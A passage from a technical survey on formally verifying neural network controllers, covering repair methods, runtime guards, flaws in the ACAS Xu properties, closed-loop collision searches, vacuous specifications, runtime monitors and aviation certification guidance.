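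If the input can occur, the property may still be wrong. The trolley may need to be slow only in the last 0.45 metres, in which case the measured distance is at most 0.5 metres and the property holds. But whoever set the original figure has to agree that 0.45 is safe, because otherwise the engineer is adjusting the requirement until the controller passes.

A third option is to restrict where the controller operates, for example by using the trolley only at docks whose buffers can absorb an impact at 0.275 metres per second. Teuber and colleagues similarly restricted their cruise control by having a separate emergency brake handle very small gaps at low speeds.

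#### Repairing the network

Changing the network can fix one failure and cause another. If the engineer subtracts 0.025 from the small controller's output, the command at 0.55 metres falls to 0.25 as required. But the command at the dock becomes −0.025, which violates the lower limit of 0, and the trolley settles 5 centimetres short of the dock. After any change, the engineer must recheck every property, including those that held before.

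Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, also object that retraining changes the controller everywhere. They add that blocking the last action before an accident isn't enough, because the car may already be going too fast to stop. The repair then has to change an earlier action.

Their method, ReachECO, works on controllers that divide the state space into cells and take one fixed action in each. Training uses gradient descent, as for ordinary networks, but the result is a digital circuit, so a repair can change one cell and leave the others exactly as they were. ReachECO

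1. computes reachable sets until one of them leads to an unsafe state,
2. looks for other actions that keep the car safe from there, and goes back a step at a time if there are none,
3. chooses one action per cell that satisfies all the demands found so far, staying close to the original controller, and
4. computes the reachable sets again from the first step that the repair affects.

For cruise control, Kresse and colleagues trained five controllers. The only safety information they gave ReachECO was that a gap of zero or less means a collision. The starting states covered about 96% of the states in which the gap is below 100 and shrinking but the car can still brake in time. ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved them safe for unlimited time, in 19 seconds on average. It changed the action in about 12.6% of the cells, mostly close to the point where braking would come too late.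 After the repair, the controllers' average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861.

For comparison, Kresse and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary ReLU controllers for 200,000 steps with the same information, but none was safe in every test run. Fine-tuning produced verified controllers when they also supplied the exact set of states from which a collision is unavoidable. With that set, fine-tuning the cell-based controllers took 25 seconds and changed 96.9% of the cells, while ReachECO took 2 seconds and changed 8.2%.

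In another test, a controller drove a simulated car through 1,000 sampled runs without a failure, but the verifier could not certify it because the reachable sets touched the unsafe region after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the verifier then certified the controller. Nobody knows whether the original controller was unsafe. The 1,000 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, but the overlap with the unsafe region could also have come from loose bounds. Making such a small repair can take less work than finding out whether it was needed.

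The method returns "unknown" if it finds no repair. So far it has only worked on systems with few state variables, and its search takes a lot of computation when the harmful action comes many steps before the accident.

#### Guarding the network at runtime

An engineer can also leave the network as it is and add a guard, a simple program that overrides it in certain situations. For the trolley, the guard could cap the command at 0.25 whenever the measured distance is 0.55 metres or less, so that the upper limit holds whatever the network outputs.

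*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to aircraft collision avoidance. The correct advisories are stored in lookup tables that take up too much memory for current avionics, so a network is used as a compressed copy. The researchers compare the network with the table at every entry and store the entries where the network is wrong in a small second table, the safety net. During flight, the system checks the safety net first and runs the network only if it finds nothing there.

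In their best configurations, the networks reproduce at least 97% of the table entries. With the safety net included, the system is almost three orders of magnitude smaller than the full table for horizontal advisories and more than one order of magnitude smaller for vertical ones. It matches the original table at every grid point, including any mistakes there. The comparison doesn't cover the states between grid points.

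Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier version that did cover them, for one pair of aircraft speeds and no time left until the closest approach. It divided the remaining states into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to check the network on each. Every box without a proof went into the safety net, whether the verifiers had found a counterexample or failed to decide. An unknown result therefore took up some memory but did not make the system less safe. The safety nets took up only 162 and 39 kilobytes, compared with 122 and 218 megabytes for the networks.

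## What a satisfied property leaves open

Most work on the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks checks the ten single-network properties from 2017, and Kaulen and colleagues list the same ten for the 2025 competition. These properties cover very little. Property 3, for example, which concerns an intruder straight ahead, applies to about one forty-millionth of the networks' input range by volume, and a network that always advised a strong left turn would satisfy it.

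Violations are hard to interpret too. According to *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023), at least 2.35% of the inputs that property 2 covers violate it on one of the networks. But property 2 only compares the score for "clear of conflict" with the scores for the other advisories, so this figure doesn't show whether any aircraft would collide.

### Collisions in the closed loop

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked for collisions directly. In their model, the own aircraft receives an advisory every second and turns at 1.5 degrees per second for a weak turn or 3 for a strong one. The aircraft collide if they are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. The other assumptions favour the networks. The intruder flies straight, both aircraft keep a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the own aircraft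 follows every advisory exactly and immediately.

Every run starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, which is beyond the networks' range. There are far too many such starts to follow forwards, so Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collisions. They also changed the controller so that it rounds positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees before a network reads them. The method

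1. divides the collision states into 1,267,200 pieces, each with a particular last advisory,
2. computes exactly which states lead to a piece one second later under that advisory,
3. runs the networks on the rounded versions of these states and keeps only those where they would really give that advisory, and
4. repeats steps 2 and 3 from the states it has kept.

If no states remain, no run can reach that piece. If the search gets beyond 60,760 feet, it has found a run from a legitimate start to a collision. Bak and Tran then replay this run on the original networks without rounding. If the collision disappears, they use finer rounding.

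The search usually took less than a minute to find a collision that also occurred with the original networks. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's angle passed from −π to π. Both numbers describe the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range, and Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause. A query with two copies of the network could test for this fault by requiring the same advisory for both angles.

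Random simulation rarely finds these cases. For aircraft at the same altitude, a batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters contained 17 collisions on average. When the aircraft were changing altitude relative to each other, the average was 0.07. In 150 million simulations with changing relative altitude, the own aircraft never flew faster than 343 feet per second in a collision, but the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

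Bak and Tran also proved that the rounded controller is safe when the own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. Teuber and colleagues object that such a proof applies only to a surrogate for the original system. An engineer could remove this objection by installing the rounding step in the aircraft, which Bak and Tran suggest might make certification easier. Their model also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft can approach each other at up to 2,400 feet per second, so they could cross the 1,000-foot collision zone between checks.

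The safety result also depends on the aircraft's speeds. Earlier researchers had proved a similar but simpler system safe with the own aircraft at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185. At these speeds, Bak and Tran's method proves the rounded ACAS Xu controller safe in about a minute, and the collisions appear only when the speeds can vary.

In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) turned the system into a series of benchmarks and ran a million simulations for each. With all the starting conditions varied and the aircraft at the same altitude, 0.0008% of the runs ended in a collision if the intruder flew straight, and between 0.041% and 0.060% did if it turned at a constant rate, which is at least 50 times as high. (The table's caption gives the unit as collisions per million, but only percentages fit the earlier simulations.) Some of the collisions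 with a turning intruder may be unavoidable, since a faster intruder that keeps turning towards the own aircraft can always catch it.

This shows that the ten properties were never a substitute for the requirement "do not collide". It does not show that the current ACAS Xu system is unsafe, because the networks compress an early prototype. An engineer can spot this problem by looking for requirements about the plant that are missing from the formulas. The remedy is to check the closed loop or derive the network's property from a proof about the plant, as Teuber and colleagues do.

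### Properties that hold for an empty reason

A property can also hold because of a mistake in the property itself. Suppose an engineer swaps the two input bounds of the docking property and requires x ≥ −0.75 and x ≤ −1. No number satisfies both, so the verifier returns unsat for every network and the property appears to hold. To detect this, the engineer can delete the output condition and run the input bounds alone:

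```
(assert (>= X[0] -0.75))
(assert (<= X[0] -1.0))
```

The answer should be sat, because any member of the input set satisfies these lines. Here it is unsat, so the input set is empty. Contradictions are harder to see when they involve several inputs. For example, a gap of at most 4 metres, a closing speed of at least 3 metres per second and at least two seconds to contact are each reasonable on their own, but no situation meets all three.

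The input set may also contain inputs while the condition in the requirement never arises. Take "whenever the trolley moves away from the dock, it stops within two seconds", or G(u < 0 ⇒ F[0,2] (u = 0)). The trolley never leaves the invariant [−1, 1], so the engineer can ask whether the network ever reverses there:

```
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (< Y[0] 0.0))
```

The answer is unsat, so the requirement holds only because the trolley never reverses. The engineer may want this, but the proof gives no evidence that the trolley can stop. A sat answer would not prove that the condition can occur, because an invariant can contain states that no run reaches. A simulated run in which the condition occurs would prove it. For longer formulas, the engineer can replace the response with "false" and check again. If the formula still holds, its condition never occurs.

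The third mistake is a permitted set so wide that nothing violates it. Suppose the engineer thinks in centimetres per second and enters the docking limit as 25 instead of 0.25. The property holds, but it would also hold for a trolley that rams the dock. A deliberately broken controller should fail the property, and the arithmetic in VNN-LIB 2.0 makes it possible to break the controller inside the query, here by adding 1 to its output:

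```
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] -0.75))
(assert (or (< (+ Y[0] 1.0) 0.0)
            (> (+ Y[0] 1.0) 25.0)))
```

A trolley that arrives 1 metre per second too fast should produce a sat answer, but the answer is unsat unless the limit is corrected to 0.25. Subtracting 1 metre per second instead of adding it tests the lower limit in the same way. The faults should be ones the requirement is meant to exclude. For the competition's pendulum benchmark, a good choice would be a controller that holds the pendulum at 50 degrees, a fault that the benchmark's formula would accept.

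### Differences between the model and the machine

A closed-loop proof applies to the plant equations, and the machine may behave differently. Suppose each command reaches the trolley's motor one second late, and the first command also comes from a measurement at x = 1:

| Second | State without delay | State with delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
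| 4 | −0.75 | −1 |
| 5 | −0.875 | −1.25 |

The delayed trolley reaches the dock at 1 metre per second and, if nothing stops it, ends up 50 centimetres past the dock. All the controller's single-network properties still hold. The proof that the trolley never passes the dock is also still correct, but only for a trolley without the delay. To include the delay, the engineer has to add the command in transit to the state and repeat the proof, which fails. Sheikhi and Bak suggest a milder version for ACAS Xu, with delays of up to a quarter of a second. Their other variants have position errors of 100 feet and weak turns of between 1.3 and 1.7 degrees per second.

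Sampling can cause similar trouble. The competition tool immrax models the controller as reacting continuously because, as Sasaki and colleagues explain, the tool doesn't yet support holding an action between samples. Suppose a steeper controller commands a speed of 3p, where p is the distance to the dock in metres. If it reacts continuously, the trolley slows smoothly and never passes the dock. If it acts once a second, it commands 1.5 metres per second at a distance of half a metre, holds that speed for a second, and ends up a metre beyond the dock. A proof that the trolley never passes the dock under continuous control therefore doesn't apply when the controller acts once a second.

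Some controllers act almost continuously, and *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) treats them as a separate problem. The method approximates an aircraft taxiing system with simpler local models and adds enough uncertainty to each to keep the proof sound. Assuming either continuous or discrete-time control is fine if it matches the hardware.

#### Writing the uncertainty into the property

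When nobody knows the exact error, the specification can require safety for every error up to some limit. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, use this form:

for every time t up to T, every error signal e and every disturbance signal d, the state at time t is not in F.

F is the set of failure states. The disturbance d acts on the plant, and the error e makes the controller act on x + e instead of the true state x. Both can vary over time in the worst possible way. Lin and colleagues combine the sensor, estimator, controller and plant into one system whose only inputs are e and d. If the controller is a neural network, a network verifier bounds its actions at each state over all permitted errors, and the analysis assumes the worst action within those bounds.

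For the trolley, a sensor error of 5 centimetres is 0.025 on the network's scale. At the dock, the network may then read −0.975 instead of −1 and command a small forward speed, so "never passes the dock" is false. The weaker property "never passes it by more than 5 centimetres" holds for unlimited time, with [−1.025, 1] as the invariant. A query for this needs both the true and the measured position. VNN-LIB only has variables for the values of networks, so a second copy of the controller can supply the true position V, and the query ignores that copy's output:

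```
(assert (>= V[0] -1.025))
(assert (<= V[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= (- X[0] V[0]) -0.025))
(assert (<= (- X[0] V[0]) 0.025))
(assert (or
  (< (- V[0] (* 0.5 Y[0])) -1.025)
  (> (- V[0] (* 0.5 Y[0])) 1.0)))
```

The answer is unsat. The third and fourth lines limit the sensor error, and the last assertion describes a next position outside the invariant.

Such a proof covers only errors within the limits it assumes. The competition's unicycle benchmark includes an error in the car's acceleration of at most 0.0001. Even if that error always pushed in the same direction and the controller never corrected it, it would move the car by just 0.005 in ten seconds, so the proof covers hardly any difference between the equations and a real car. Lin and colleagues point out that the limits can always be made large enough to contain every error the system meets, though this makes the analysis more pessimistic.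 Someone still has to measure the errors on the real machine to know how large the limits must be.

#### Checking the assumptions during operation

A runtime monitor, a small program that runs alongside the controller, can check for situations that the proof doesn't cover. The simplest monitor tests whether each input lies in the verified set. For the trolley, the true position may lie between −1.025 and 1 and the sensor may be wrong by up to 0.025, so the measured position must lie between −1.05 and 1.025. In the example with the delay, this check raises no alarm until second 5, when the trolley is already past the dock.

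A better monitor also compares each measurement with the one the plant equation predicts. If the model is right, the two differ only because of the sensor errors in the old and new measurements, so by at most 0.05. If the motor is wired backwards, a trolley at x = 1 should move to 0.5 but moves to 1.5, and the monitor detects the fault after one second. It detects the delay at second 4, when the trolley should be at −0.75 but is at −1. By then a command for half a metre per second is on its way to the motor, and a stop command would also arrive a second late. So the monitor needs a fallback that still works at the moment of the alarm, and the engineer also has to verify the monitor and fallback together.

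Monitors can also come from a proof. ModelPlex derives a formula from a control envelope that engineers have proved safe, and the formula can be used to check whether a given action follows the envelope. Teuber and colleagues check this formula on the whole network in advance, but it can also run on board and test each action as it occurs. Checking the input is much harder for camera controllers, because the monitor would have to decide whether the verified generator could have produced the image.

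### The dispute over usefulness

In *Is Neural Network Verification Useful and What Is Next?*, Johnson (2025), one of the organisers of the closed-loop competition, credits verification research with handling larger networks and more kinds of tasks, and with case studies from autonomy to medicine. He then asks whether this progress has been useful so far, and where it hasn't.

One reason for doubt is that the available specifications are too few and too local. Many cover only small regions around known data points because, as Cordeiro and colleagues explain, nobody has an exact description of the inputs that most networks will receive in operation. Local robustness is also easy to state for any network because it requires no knowledge of what the network is for. Properties that reflect the task have to come from experts, who supplied about ten for ACAS Xu. Closed-loop proofs have often been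 local too. Sheikhi and Bak mention earlier work on ACAS Xu that allowed only a few hundred feet of uncertainty in position around specific test cases.

The usual reply is that a proof need not establish safety alone. It is one item of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, alongside tests, monitors and the design of the surrounding system. Christensen and colleagues cite a review of certification methods which concluded that formal verification, runtime monitoring and architectural restrictions each meet only some of the objectives. They also describe a complete safety case for an ACAS Xu controller that combines networks with a safety net. It uses the original lookup table as the formal specification, so exact agreement with the table counts as exhaustive verification. The safety case therefore also needs evidence that the table is right. Teuber and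 colleagues note that other researchers showed the original ACAS X proposal to be unsafe.

The reply is reasonable, but a proof counts as evidence only if it bears on the hazard, and property 3 provides almost no evidence about collisions over a whole encounter. A property that Teuber and colleagues derive from a control envelope is much stronger evidence, because a theorem connects it to the safety of the loop. The same network verifiers can check both properties, so the criticism applies mainly to the choice of properties. Verification has also been useful for finding faults, such as the collisions that random simulation almost never finds. Finding faults may be its main use in control for now, since Teuber and colleagues found few other controllers that were safe for unlimited time and could serve as case studies.

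### What certification guidance asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) states objectives for machine learning in a series of concept papers and leaves the choice of methods to the applicant. Testing alone is not enough to meet these objectives. According to Christensen and colleagues' summary, they include measurable limits on how well the network generalises, verification against formal requirements, and evidence of stable behaviour across all intended operating conditions, including rare ones.

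Formal proofs can supply part of this evidence. In a joint project that ended in 2023, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace found that formal methods could help show stability, robustness and intended behaviour. Their demonstration used a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for maintenance on the ground, not a controller, and they concluded that the tools needed to scale better.

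The guidance is still changing. EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which adds more highly automated systems and reinforcement learning, a common way to train controllers by trial and error. EASA accepted comments until 12 August and still called the issue "proposed" in a paper for a conference in September (EASA, 2026). It has also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, a second proposal, applying these specifications to particular areas of aviation, was due in 2026.

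The industry standard is not finished either. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, which are writing the standard, gave a target date of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the document as a draft due on 31 December 2026. The first issue covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and don't change in operation, and it stops at assurance level C, while the most critical functions require level B or A. The training of the ACAS Xu networks would qualify because they learned from a table, but the system would probably need a higher level than C because a wrong advisory can cause a collision. A separate report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027. The presentation describes safety in machine learning as performance at agreed thresholds with accepted errors, which is weaker than a proof for every input.

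In the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) reviews verification methods for systems such as flight control and collision avoidance. It finds that people are still uncertain how to certify these systems with confidence.

Outside aviation, the international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) gives a methodology for using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It is therefore relevant to properties of a single network, not to those of the closed loop.
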